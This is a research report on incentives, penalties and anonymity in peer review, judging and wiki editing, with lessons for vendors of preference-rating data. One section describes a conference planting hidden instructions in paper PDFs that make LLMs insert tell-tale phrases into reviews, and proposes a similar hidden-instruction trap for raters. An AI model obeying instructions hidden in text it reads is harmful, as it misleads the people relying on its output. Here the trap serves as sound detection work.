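Publishing review times discouraged some people from reviewing (p = 0.045), and those who accepted had, if anything, been slightly slower in the past. Chetty and colleagues suggest that diligent reviewers may worry more about their reputation and so be more likely to decline. At the psychiatric journal, by contrast, reviewers who declined to be named wrote weaker reviews. Neither result is strong, but together they make it unsafe to assume that publicity mainly drives away careless reviewers.

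Publishing how long reviewers took sped up only professors with tenure. Untenured reviewers took the same time either way, perhaps because they were already anxious to impress the editors, who are usually senior people in their field. Money had more effect on them, with 78% of untenured reviewers meeting the deadline for payment, compared with 58% of tenured ones.

The trial measured quality by whether the editor followed the reviewer's recommendation and by the length of the report. How often editors followed recommendations did not change, but reviewers in the cash and publicity groups wrote reports about 100 words, or 11%, shorter than the others did. Neither measure is very good, because a reviewer who correctly guesses what the editor thinks will do well on the first, and a shorter report may just be more concise.

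The trial is also a better test of whether payment destroys people's own motivation than the short experiments on crowd workers, because it began with professionals who were reviewing for free. After about 15 months the journal stopped paying but kept the 28-day deadline. Over the next six months, reviewers in the formerly paid group were no slower than those who had never been offered money. This is a mild test, because three-quarters of reviewers had handled only one paper and had little chance to get used to being paid.

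*Critical Care Medicine* later tested a larger payment, alternating between two weeks of offering reviewers $250 for a completed review and two weeks of offering nothing. Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, found that 49.8% of invitations with the offer led to a review, compared with 42.2% without it. Paid reviews arrived about a day sooner.

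Editors scored 62% of the reports and found no difference in quality. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, by the same researchers, reports a median score of 75 out of 100 for both groups. On the scale in *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025), a score in the seventies means the comments help the editor reach a decision. The journal paid for any completed review, whatever its quality, so the offer gave reviewers no financial reason to do better.

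Most of the money went to people who would have reviewed anyway. The 206 paid reviews cost $51,500 and included about 31 that the journal would not have received without paying, so each extra review cost over $1,600.

### Pay that depends on an editor's grade

*Biology Open*, a journal of the non-profit publisher The Company of Biologists, pays only for reviews that its editors consider good enough. The payments began with a six-month pilot on 20 papers in 2024. According to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), the journal tried both a retainer of £600 a quarter for reviewing up to three papers and a fee of £220 per paper. The per-paper fee became its standard method in 2025.

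Reviewers apply to join a pool. The conditions in The Company of Biologists' *Fast and fair peer review* include answering invitations within one working day, delivering the review within four, following a published rubric and letting the journal publish the review alongside the paper. Daniel Gorelick, the editor-in-chief, told Wilson (2026), in *ECR Asks*, that reviewers whose work is only passable get an email about what to improve, while those whose work is poor get no money and no more invitations.

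In June 2026 Gorelick and his colleague Alejandra Clark posted the results in *Expanded implementation of Fast & Fair paid peer review*. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that the average wait for a first decision was 5.5 working days under the paid scheme and 37.7 under conventional review. Reviewers accepted 67% of paid invitations and 23% of conventional ones. Of those who accepted, 98% of the paid reviewers and 87% of the conventional ones finished. Editors gave fewer low scores to the paid reviews. The journal accepted about the same share of papers under both schemes.

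The comparison between paid and conventional reviews is not randomised. Gorelick (2026) explains in *Biology Open 2025* that, once the scheme became the default, papers got conventional review if nobody in the pool had the right expertise or if a sister journal had already rejected them. Reviewers may be harder to find for both kinds of paper. The pilot was not randomised either. *Fast & Fair peer review* (2025) reports that it covered every paper assigned to two of the journal's ten editors.

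The reviewers also differed. Those in the pool had volunteered for fast paid work and had usually held a PhD for at least five years, whereas conventional invitations went to people who had made no such commitment. In the *Critical Care Medicine* trial, a similar payment raised acceptance of review invitations by only 5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, compared with the 44-point gap reported at *Biology Open*. Most of the *Biology Open* gap therefore probably comes from signing people up in advance.

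The conditional fee's effect on quality is harder to determine. In theory, a bonus should lead to fewer low-scoring reviews, but so would screening out weak applicants. The editors who grade the reviews also presumably know which ones are paid, which could influence their grades.

Pay that depends on an editor's approval could tempt reviewers to say what the editor wants to hear. *Biology Open* limits this by publishing a rubric, so reviewers know what a good review contains and can earn the fee whether they praise or criticise the paper. A data vendor could also grade raters' written reasons against a published rubric. Grading their votes would be riskier, since most preference pairs have no correct answer.

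### Why speed changes more easily than quality

Reviewers did more of what the journal rewarded or measured. A deadline, a reminder and $100 made them faster, and offering $250 per finished review increased the number they finished. Only *Biology Open* tied money to quality, and the effect of its fee cannot be separated from the effect of its choice of reviewers. Computer science conferences have instead tried threatening careless reviewers with sanctions.

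Signing was different because it exposed the content of the review and could have made reviewers more careful. It probably had so little effect because reviewers were already accountable to an editor who knew their names, read their reviews and could one day handle their own papers. The students who became careless under complete anonymity weren't accountable to anyone in this way. If this explanation is right, raters whose vendor already knows them and checks their work would become only slightly more careful if they were named publicly. A vendor that collects votes from untraceable visitors might get much more careful votes by giving each visitor a lasting account.

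The largest difference in review quality in these trials was between reviewers who were willing to sign their reviews and those who refused. At the psychiatric journal, willing reviewers scored 0.36 points higher than refusers when both were anonymous, and signing added another 0.21 points.

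## Judges and conference reviewers whose names were hidden or exposed

Evidence on the effects of hiding names, or revealing them against people's wishes, has to come from reforms and accidents, because a journal could not ethically promise its reviewers anonymity and then expose half of them at random. The most useful cases are a rule change in figure skating that hid judges' names and a software bug that revealed the names of conference reviewers.

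### Figure skating without names

After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, began hiding which judge gave which mark. According to Sportcal, a sports business news service, the ISU did this to reduce the risk of outside influence on judges.

Hiding which judge gave which mark works like a secret ballot. A national federation that bribes or threatens a judge can't check that it got the mark it asked for, so the judge can promise a favour and then mark honestly. But journalists and researchers need the same information to find biased judges. Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, examined whether anonymous judging in figure skating did more to disrupt collusion or to protect it from scrutiny.

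Before the reform, a researcher could compare the mark from a skater's compatriot with the other judges' marks for the same performance. A consistent gap suggested national bias. Higher marks from the other judges whenever a compatriot was on the panel suggested vote trading. After the reform, outsiders could no longer separate the two, so Zitzewitz measured their combined effect, which was how much better skaters did when one of the judges came from their country. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* describes data from 16 competitions between 2000 and 2002, when judges' identities were public, and 23 events between 2002 and 2004. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the reform.

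Anonymity may not have caused the increase, because the ISU also changed other parts of the judging system, including how it combined the marks. The safer conclusion is that the reforms as a whole did not reduce favouritism.

Anonymous marking made individual bias much harder to find. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points for compatriots, and an honest judge's marks typically differ from the panel's average by 0.15. A single performance can't reveal the bias, but over 36 performances by compatriots, random variation in the judge's average falls to 0.025, and a bias of 0.1 stands out. This calculation requires knowing which 36 marks came from the same judge. Otherwise, an outsider sees only the panel's average, which a single biased judge on a panel of nine moves by about 0.01.

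Giving each judge a permanent number would have been enough to find the pattern. But if judge 7 kept favouring one country's skaters, that country's federation would soon work out who judge 7 was, and could again check whether the judge was doing it favours.

Prat's argument for concealing decisions doesn't help here, because no later event proves a skating mark wrong.

Who chooses the judges also matters. Biased judges were less likely to get an Olympic place in ski jumping, where officials chose judges centrally, but more likely to get one in figure skating, where national federations chose them. Skating judges were therefore accountable to federations that benefited from their bias, and publishing the judges' marks could have helped the federations reward it. Similarly, a data vendor could keep careful records on every rater and still promote those who tell its client what it wants to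 hear.

Figure skating took more than a decade to end anonymous judging. Associated Press' *ISU rejects proposals to amend age limits* (2014) reported that the ISU's congress had voted down a proposal to end it. According to the skating journalist Beverley Smith, 30 members voted for the change and 24 against, which left the proposal six votes short of a two-thirds majority. The ISU restored named scores in 2016. Zitzewitz had also suggested a database of marks that independent researchers could check, since publishing names does little unless somebody analyses the scores and can act on the results.

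### The ICLR leak

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It runs its peer review on OpenReview, a non-profit platform. Authors and their reviewers do not know each other's identities. During a discussion period, authors reply to the reviews and reviewers can change their scores. An area chair then weighs the arguments and recommends a decision.

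On the morning of 27 November 2025, the organisers learned of a bug that let outsiders look up all these names. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already collected details of more than 10,000 papers (45% of the conference's total), and the data were circulating online. Early the next morning, the organisers found that someone had posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers.

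ICLR reported that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. It also learned of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. In a later retrospective, ICLR wrote that these approaches had made reviewers feel pressured to change their scores.

People may have exploited the bug as early as 11 November, while the discussion was under way, so stopping the leak was not enough. Nobody could tell which score changes since then came from a good reply by the authors and which came from a threat. The organisers froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began, and gave each paper a new area chair whose name had not leaked. This also erased honest changes, so the organisers asked the new chairs to read the discussion and judge where it would have led. The organisers considered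 starting again with new reviewers but decided the workload would be unreasonable.

The incident shows that some people will retaliate against reviewers or try to bribe them if they learn their names. ICLR did not publish the number of reviewers affected, so the rate is unknown. Retaliation seemed rare at the BMJ, but reviewers there had agreed to sign their reviews. The ICLR reviewers had criticised papers under a promise of anonymity. After a decision, a threat can only be revenge, but their names came out while they could still change their scores, so a threat might have got a paper accepted.

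Other organisers also took the risk seriously. ACL Rolling Review, a shared review service for language technology conferences, said in its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) that it had replaced chairs on nine papers, partly to protect them from retaliation, although it had no evidence that the papers' authors had looked up the names. In *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, NeurIPS threatened to penalise anyone who harassed or exposed reviewers, possibly with a ban from the conference.

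The leak cannot show whether exposure makes reviews better or worse, because reviewers wrote their initial reviews before the bug appeared and the organisers discarded the scores that changed afterwards. Comparing the 45% of papers in the leaked data with the rest wouldn't help much, because somebody could have looked up the other papers' reviewers without publishing their names. ICLR found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to previous years, which suggests that the new area chairs used the scores in the usual way, but not that the scores or the decisions were right.

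### Penalties without publicity

Conferences can hold reviewers accountable without naming them publicly, because most reviewers also submit papers and the organisers know who they are. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) began doing this in 2025. It had about 9,000 reviewers and more than 30,000 authors the year before, so it required nearly all authors to be available to review. Area chairs could flag a review as "highly irresponsible" if, for example, it was one sentence long, came from a chatbot or missed a substantial part of the paper. They were not to flag reviews over disagreements or small misunderstandings. The programme chairs, who run the conference, could then reject the flagged reviewer's own papers.

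ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) confirms that CVPR rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted. The effect on other reviewers is less clear. *Opening Remarks from CVPR 2025*, an account of the conference by the software company Voxel51, reports that the share of reviews rated below expectations fell from 9% to 6%. The threat of rejection may have improved reviews, but the new rules on who had to review also changed the pool of reviewers. Area chairs may also have given fewer bad ratings once they knew that these could get a reviewer's paper rejected, as employers on the freelance market did when their scores began to affect workers' prospects.

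The penalty also falls on co-authors who did nothing wrong. This gives them a reason to press a colleague to finish a review, and ACL Rolling Review asks teams to check on one another. But it also keeps good research out of the conference for reasons unrelated to the research.

Milder penalties reduce this harm. *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, by Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, describes one that closely matches the offence. If a reviewer is late, neither they nor their co-authors can see the reviews of their own papers until the reviewer finishes. At worst, they lose the first five days of the period for replying. NeurIPS reserved rejection of a reviewer's own papers for those who were grossly negligent, and notified them first so that they could fix the problem. ACL Rolling Review instead bars irresponsible reviewers from submitting papers in the next cycle.

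CVPR also planned to send other conferences private records of each reviewer's quality and lateness. This would make it harder for reviewers to escape a bad reputation by moving to another conference, without telling authors who criticised them. CVPR had also intended to show reviewers' names to their fellow reviewers after announcing its decisions, but it dropped that plan because authors might find out the names and reviewers of rejected papers needed protection.

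### Catching a broken promise

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) carried out a much larger enforcement action in 2026. Some reviewers worked under a rule that banned large language models (LLMs), while others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing. Reviewers who strongly preferred the permissive rule did not have to follow the ban.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how conference organisers caught reviewers who broke the rules on using LLMs. They added an instruction to each paper's PDF, hidden from human readers, that told an LLM to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A person checked every suspicious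 review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

They found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. They rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers, about 2% of submissions. They also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 people who had used LLMs for more than half of their reviews.

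The 1% figure understates how often reviewers broke the ban. It is a share of all reviews, including those by reviewers who were allowed to use LLMs. If the ban had covered half of all reviews, about 2% of those would have broken it. The method also missed anyone who rewrote the text or removed the instruction, and the trick was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless offenders.

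These reviewers had explicitly accepted the ban, the conference knew who they were, and they risked losing their own papers. They may have broken it anyway because they did not expect to get caught. Suppose using a chatbot saves four hours, and losing a paper would waste 200 hours of work. Someone who cares only about their time will cheat if they think the chance of detection is below 2%. A severe penalty does little to deter people who think detection is very unlikely, though the 2026 rejections may have changed what reviewers expect.

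A data vendor could adapt the method to preference pairs, although a vote contains much less information than a review. It could hide an instruction to pick the clearly worse response in each of five easy pairs. Suppose a careful rater picks the worse response 5% of the time and a chatbot follows the instruction 80% of the time. If the vendor flags anyone who picks the worse response at least four times, it will flag about 74% of raters who paste everything into a chatbot, about 19% of raters who choose at random, and about one careful rater in 33,000. This won't work on raters who copy only the visible text or show the chatbot a screenshot.

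ICML punished reviewers for using a forbidden tool regardless of the quality of their reviews, while ICLR focused more on quality. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any LLM use, ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews, and told area chairs which reviews both detectors classified as entirely machine-written. The chairs considered this when judging whether a review was poor. ICLR said it would remove reviewers from its pool if their reviews were repeatedly flagged as low-quality. This approach allows good reviews written with a chatbot's help, but it relies on chairs to notice bad reviews that sound competent.

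### Reviewers with stolen identities

All these penalties depend on the organisers knowing who the reviewer is. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025) report in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* that OpenReview's staff found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities in investigations in 2024 and 2025.

In the basic scheme, a dishonest researcher signs up as a reviewer under another researcher's name, with that person's publications and an email address the impostor controls. The impostor then tries to get assigned to their own paper, either by expressing interest in it or by adjusting the profile so that it matches the paper closely in the assignment software. If this works, they write themselves a favourable review. Some people created several fake reviewers to improve their chances.

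OpenReview had confirmed that someone controlled the email address for each of the 94 profiles, but not who that person was. Ninety-two of the addresses were at reputable universities, and the other two used the domain of a defunct institution. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, so an impostor with that access could choose one that resembled a real professor's name. Such accounts are worse than ordinary pseudonyms that are easy to create, because a newcomer can start with someone else's good reputation instead of none.

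Shah and colleagues recommend checking that a reviewer uses the same email address or account as whoever wrote the publications the reviewer lists. An established researcher could vouch for new reviewers without such a record, provided the researcher faces consequences if the newcomer cheats. Shah and colleagues also suggest looking closely at profiles created just before a deadline, and note that some conferences assign papers partly at random, which makes it harder for impostors to reach a particular paper. ORCID, a widely used system of researcher identifiers, does not solve the problem by itself because it neither checks identities nor prevents duplicates.

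The 94 profiles are only the ones staff found, so they don't show how common the fraud is. But they show that people will go to considerable trouble to control a judgment that affects their careers. A vendor checking its raters would more likely face people who want extra accounts for the money, but an email check would be just as weak against them.

### Rewards for good reviews

Penalties target the worst reviewers and give everyone else little reason to improve. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, propose letting authors rate the reviews they receive. To keep authors from punishing criticism with low ratings, the conference would first release only the summary, strengths and questions. Authors would rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and whether the questions were constructive, and only then see the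 weaknesses and the score. Reviewers with high ratings would earn digital badges to display on their academic profiles, while those with consistently low ratings could face limits on future reviewing and submissions.

Kim and colleagues anticipate that reviewers might pad the strengths to please authors, and suggest a length limit. They would exempt reviewers of papers with no real strengths, and ask authors to justify any claim that a chatbot wrote the review. But authors can often guess the verdict from faint praise, so reviewers still have a reason to be kind. A chatbot can also easily write a fluent summary with sensible questions, so authors would be rating the part of a review that reveals least about the reviewer's own effort. Kim and colleagues would give authors a chatbot's review for comparison, but a reviewer using a chatbot could ask it for a different style.

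Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, argues that rejecting papers is too harsh a penalty for ordinary bad reviewing, such as demanding "more experiments" from every paper. He also thinks that compulsory reviewing produces rushed work by people who want only to protect their own submissions. His alternative is a currency called OpenReview Points, which several conferences would share. He gives these prices purely as an illustration:

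| Ways to earn points | Points | Ways to spend points | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a standard review | 1 | Decline a review assignment | 5 |
| Complete an emergency review | 2 | Exempt a co-author from reviewing | 10 |
| Be named an outstanding reviewer | 3 extra | Get another expert reviewer for a disputed paper | 50 |
| Take on that extra review | 50 | Attend a conference free | 100 |

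Authors might also deposit 10 points per paper and get them back unless the paper was clearly not ready. Zhong prefers points to money because a fee high enough to deter careless submissions would exclude researchers without wealthy institutions. For the same reason, he would ban selling or giving away points.

The point values would need adjusting, because one review of a disputed paper earns as much as 50 ordinary reviews, which would give reviewers a strong reason to want disputes. Zhong acknowledges other objections, including that points could turn a scholarly duty into a game, favour people with more free time and lose value as they accumulate. He replies that peer review already runs on incentives, that extra work by people with spare time benefits everyone, and that points could expire.

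The hardest part is deciding who deserves to lose points. Zhong would deduct them if a paper's other reviewers agreed, unanimously or nearly so, that a review was unacceptable and the area chair confirmed it. He accepts some mistakes because losing a few points does little harm. Suppose 10 reviews in 100 are bad, and this process penalises six of them along with two of the 90 good ones. A quarter of the penalties would then be undeserved. Random mistakes might be tolerable, but these would probably fall most often on reviewers who disagreed with everyone else, giving anyone with an unpopular opinion a reason to keep quiet.

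Zhong has no experimental results, and argues that nobody can rerun a conference under different policies to compare them. That is true of a whole conference, but organizers could still offer points to a random half of the reviewers, much as Chetty and colleagues randomly assigned gift cards at the *Journal of Public Economics*.

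## Wikis and comment sections when identity rules changed

Conference organizers know who their reviewers are, but the people who run wikis and comment sections often know little about their contributors. When a site starts requiring contributors to reveal more about themselves, average quality can rise for several reasons. As with signed peer review, the new rule may change who takes part, how carefully they work, or both. It may also help moderators catch bad contributions and keep banned people out.

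### 136 wikis that suddenly required accounts

In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied wikis on Wikia (now Fandom), a hosting site where volunteers write about subjects such as video games and television series. Anyone could edit these wikis without an account until 136 of them began to require one, at the request or with the consent of their administrators. Contributors could still use a made-up name, so the change moved them from near-anonymity to pseudonymity.

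The wikis switched at different times, so Hill and Shaw counted weeks from each wiki's own switch and compared the eight weeks before it with the eight weeks after. A wiki that was already growing would have had more edits afterwards in any case. To allow for this, they fitted a separate curve to each wiki and measured the sudden jump at the switch:

$$\ln E[Y_{it}] = \tau A_{it} + a_i + b_i t + c_i t^2$$

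Here Y is the number of edits of a given kind on wiki i in week t, and A is 0 before the switch and 1 after it. The terms with a, b and c describe the wiki's own trend, and τ is the jump at the switch. Because the formula uses logarithms, the requirement multiplies the expected number of edits by e^τ. For low-quality edits τ was −1.477, which gives a multiplier of 0.23, so these edits fell by 77%.

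Hill and Shaw counted an edit as low-quality if another user later reverted it, meaning they restored the page to exactly its earlier state. An edit that nobody reverts may still be trivial, so they also scored how much of the added text lasted. Each added word earns the edit one point for each of the next seven versions of the page that still contains it. An edit that adds 20 words earns 140 points if they all survive, but 90 if somebody cuts ten of them after two versions.

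| Weekly figure for a typical wiki | Before | After | Change | Change among people who already had accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% | Does not apply |
| Edits that someone later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% | −55% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% | −37% |
| Lasting-text score | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% | −38% |

The typical wiki lost 242 edits a week, and only 34 of them were the kind that other users revert, so it lost about six good edits for each bad one it avoided. An administrator could easily miss this loss because the share of edits that users reverted fell from 6.7% to 2.4%, which looks like a success.

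Some of the missing good edits were probably reverts of vandalism that no longer happened. But 34 fewer bad edits a week can explain at most about 34 of the 208 missing good ones. Reverts also add nothing to the lasting-text score, which fell by even more.

The drop in editing by people who already had accounts is surprising, because the requirement did not affect them directly. Hill and Shaw think that edits by outsiders, even poor ones, prompt regular members to correct and extend them. Alternatively, administrators may have asked for the change during a burst of public interest, such as after a game's release, that brought in both vandals and good editors. All kinds of editing would then have fallen together if the interest faded. Hill and Shaw's fitted curves allow for a gradual rise and fall in editing, but not a sudden one. They partly tested this explanation by excluding the administrators'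 own edits, which made the effects slightly larger, but they had no comparable wikis without the change.

The results also varied a lot between wikis, with good edits falling on 86 and rising on 50. The increase in new accounts is the weakest finding because it depends on a few large wikis.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Hill and Shaw cite a study by Jay and colleagues in which a citizen science platform, where volunteers classify scientific material, got over 60% more classifications when it did not require accounts. Classifying is closer to rating than encyclopedia writing is. The Portuguese-language Wikipedia banned editing without an account in 2020. Bayer's *IP editors, inclusiveness and empathy, cyclones, and world heritage* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, found no significant harm from the ban. Administrators also had less to do. But the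 Foundation used a cruder method, comparing monthly counts of active editors with those of a year earlier.

Six good contributions for one bad one is a poor trade on a wiki, where anyone can undo a bad edit. Votes are different because they get added up. Suppose the typical wiki's weekly edits were instead votes on a single pair of responses, 60% of honest voters preferred A, and every bad vote went to B. Without accounts, the result would typically miss the true 60% by about 4.4 percentage points. With accounts it would miss by about 2.8, despite having far fewer votes. If the bad votes were random clicks, the site without accounts would do slightly better, missing by 2.0 points rather than 2.4. Requiring accounts therefore helps mainly against people who all push the same way. (This assumes that the honest voters who leave have the same tastes as those who stay.)

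### One-time contributors and Tor users

Requiring accounts can turn away good contributors. In *Reputation and Reliability in Collective Goods*, Anthony, Smith and Williamson (2009) measured the reliability of contributors to the French and Dutch Wikipedias by how much of each person's text survived. Registered users who contributed a lot wrote reliable text, as theories of reputation predict, but the most reliable text came from people without accounts who had contributed only once.

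This makes sense if these contributors are people who, for example, notice a wrong date in an article about their home town, fix it and leave. They edit only because they know the answer. The result does not show that anonymity makes people careful, because these contributors, unlike most paid raters, chose the one thing they would write about. The measure may also overstate their accuracy, since a small correction on a page that few people read is likely to survive even if it is wrong.

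Until 2025, Wikipedia published the IP address of anyone who edited without an account, so it did not really treat these editors as anonymous. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection, and it can reveal a rough location or an employer. Tor, a free network that passes traffic through several volunteers' computers, hides a user's IP address. Wikipedia has tried to block Tor since at least 2005, but some edits got through.

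*Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) compares 11,363 edits that Tor users made to the English Wikipedia between 2007 and 2018, despite its block on Tor, with edits that other people made in the same months. Four coders also read samples of the edits and judged whether each one damaged the article, without seeing who had made it.

| Who made the edit | Share that other users reverted, up to 2013 | Share the coders judged harmless |
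|---|---|---|
| Tor users | 41.1% | 70.1% |
| People without accounts, visible IP address | 30.3% | 72.1% |
| People making their first edit with an account | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| Account holders with earlier edits | 5.5% | About 93% |

Tor users had many more edits reverted than other people without accounts, but the coders saw almost no difference between the two groups. Suspicion may explain part of the gap, since 7.6% of the reasons given for reverting Tor edits mentioned something like a proxy or a ban. So the revert rate partly measures how other editors treat a type of contributor, which is a problem for any study that uses it to measure quality, including Hill and Shaw's.

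Having an account made no visible difference by itself, either. People making their first edit with one did no better than Tor users. Account holders with a history did much better than any of these groups. Some of them had presumably learned the rules, and people whose edits kept getting reverted had presumably given up. As the theory of cheap pseudonyms would predict, a new account has no record to protect, so this comparison is weak evidence of what a rater with two years of good scores would do.

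Tor users did behave differently in arguments. Wikipedia bars anyone from reverting a page more than three times in 24 hours. Tran and colleagues found 30 clear violations by Tor users and another 102 possible ones in which the person seemed to have switched IP addresses. They found 13 in the three comparison groups combined. Many of the clear violations involved someone repeatedly deleting administrators' warnings about vandalism. A limit like this is hard to enforce when nobody can link the actions to one person.

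The Tor users in this dataset were an unusual group, because Wikipedia blocked most people who tried to contribute through Tor. Those who got through may have been more persistent or luckier. *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019) examined such edits in detail and also found that many fitted Wikipedia's norms.

### Wikipedia stops publishing IP addresses

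In 2025 Wikipedia stopped publicly showing the IP addresses of people who edit without an account. The English edition switched on 4 November, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*, report that more than a thousand other wikis had already switched. Someone who edits without logging in now gets a temporary account with a name like "~2025-01234-78". Administrators and trusted editors who have been given the right can still look up the IP address, but everyone else sees only the temporary name.

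A temporary name hides more about the person than an IP address did, but it also changes which edits other people can link to each other. All edits from one browser carry the same temporary name, even if the person moves to another internet connection. But someone who clears the browser's cookies gets a new name. Before the change, their edits would have appeared under the same IP address.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* covers the English and Spanish Wikipedias, the image library Commons and the database Wikidata. It compares the 30 days up to 31 October 2025 with the 30 days from 13 November, then compares that change with the change between the same dates in earlier years. The number of edits, the number of new accounts and the share of edits by logged-out users did not change significantly.

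An earlier comparison, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Analyzing the roll-out of temp accounts on major pilots*, gave similar results for 18 wikis that switched in June 2025. It also found no significant change in how often other users reverted edits by logged-out users. The clearest change was in the share of blocks that administrators placed on IP addresses, which fell from 46.3% to 20.4%. Over the same weeks in the three comparison years, it had fallen by only three to five percentage points. The total number of blocks did not change significantly, so administrators seem to have blocked temporary accounts instead of IP addresses.

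Thirty days of data would have shown a collapse in editing but could easily miss a moderate effect, such as a modest loss of contributors. Suppose the change in editing from October to November normally varies by about 4 percentage points from year to year. Comparing 2025 with the average of three earlier years then gives a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a fall of 8% would not be statistically significant.

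Thirty days is also too short to show slow effects. Vandals need time to learn that new names are easy to get, and volunteers who find the work more tiresome may take months to quit. A longer comparison would be harder to interpret because the rules changed again. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Update temporary account creation rate limits* describes "persistent feedback" from English Wikipedia's editors about the number of temporary accounts. In mid-December 2025 the Foundation cut the limit on creating them from six a day to two a day, with further limits of four a week and six a month. One commenter objected that the third person to use a library computer in a day couldn't edit.

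### Patrollers who said the work got harder

Patrollers are volunteers who look for vandalism and for people who secretly use several accounts. They said checking temporary accounts could take longer because they could no longer easily see which edits belonged together, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Improve patrolling tools for connected temporary accounts*.

The Foundation tested this complaint with public records. Its *Patrolling metrics from enwiki SPI/AIV* reports that investigations into suspected multiple accounts took a median of 15.4 hours in 2024, 5.7 hours in 2025 and 5.3 hours after the switch. Reports of vandalism arrived at about the same rate as before. The Foundation concluded that there was no sign of harm in either record, but it attributed the fall between 2024 and 2025 to a drive to clear the backlog. Single cases lasted anywhere from two minutes to 108 days.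 The Foundation's *Pull and normalize data from enwiki SPI* notes that the figures leave out cases that are still open, which could include the hardest ones.

More importantly, the records show how long a case stays open, not how long patrollers work on it. A patroller who used to need ten minutes and now needs 30 can still close the case the same afternoon, so the patrollers could be right even though the records look normal. Their complaints are not a representative sample either. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Temporary accounts* reports a small survey on the first pilot wikis, in which 72% of 54 respondents reported no disruption to their work and 20% reported some. A larger survey of English Wikipedia's patrollers drew 676 responses in April 2026, but the Foundation has kept the results internal.

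Data vendors could face the same trade-off. Giving raters a new number for every project improves their privacy, but staff lose the easiest way to find duplicate accounts. They would need a restricted list that links each rater's numbers, much as trusted editors on Wikipedia can still look up IP addresses.

### Two experiments with random assignment

In 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation also tried persuading people to register. Its *Scale updated logged-out edit warning on mobile to all wikis* describes an experiment in which some people about to edit on mobile phones without an account saw a friendlier message encouraging them to create one. Compared with a control group, 27% more people created accounts and 16% fewer got temporary ones. The rate of constructive edits did not change significantly.

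The experiment could hardly have detected whether lasting accounts make people more careful, so we can't conclude that they don't. Suppose 10% of the control group registered, so that 12.7% did with the new message. Then the message changed the decision of fewer than three people in 100. Even if an account raised the share of constructive edits among those people by 20 percentage points, the average for the whole group would rise by only about half a point. The experiment does show that a website can get more people to take a lasting identity without shutting out those who refuse.

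Lasting identities also let a community reward people. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested such a reward with about 4,000 newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia. Each month she gave a community award, with no money attached, to a random selection of newcomers who had done useful work. Recipients were about 20% more likely to still be editing the following month, and some of the effect lasted a year.

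The award went to a pseudonym in a community the person had only just joined, so it could not have helped their career. Apparently people can care about the reputation of a made-up name, which matters for raters whom others know only by a number. Because Gallus chose the recipients at random from people who had all done useful work, the difference must come from the award and not from the kind of person who wins one. But she mainly measured whether people stayed, not whether they took more care. Paid raters may also respond differently, particularly if they want a raise and the vendor offers a badge instead.

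### Three identity rules at one newspaper

News sites have long hoped that real names would improve their comment sections. *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim, Wyss et al., 2020) analysed 45 million comments on the *Huffington Post*, an American news site that changed its identity rules twice between January 2013 and May 2015. At first, commenters used pseudonyms they could easily replace. In December 2013 the site began requiring them to authenticate their accounts, although other readers still saw only their pseudonyms. In June 2014 it moved its comments to Facebook, where people are supposed to use their real names.

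The researchers measured the "cognitive complexity" of the comments, which they inferred from the words people used. Scores were lowest under disposable pseudonyms, rose to their highest under lasting ones, and then fell partway back under real names. Disqus, a company that runs comment sections for other websites, also found that users gave the best ratings to comments by people with lasting pseudonyms.

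The middle rule combined a lasting pseudonym with a check by the platform, so it matches the verified condition as well as the pseudonymous one. We therefore can't tell from it whether a lasting name would have been enough without the check. Unlike a real name, the public pseudonym let people speak without their boss or relatives finding out. Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking system on the social network X, also gives its contributors lasting aliases.

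The decline under real names is harder to interpret, because the move to Facebook brought new software and probably a different group of commenters. People may have written simpler comments because their friends could see them, or because Facebook's comment box encouraged short replies. A complex comment also isn't necessarily better or more honest. A comment like "I just prefer the first answer" scores low on complexity but may give exactly the information a developer wants.

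### Following the same people

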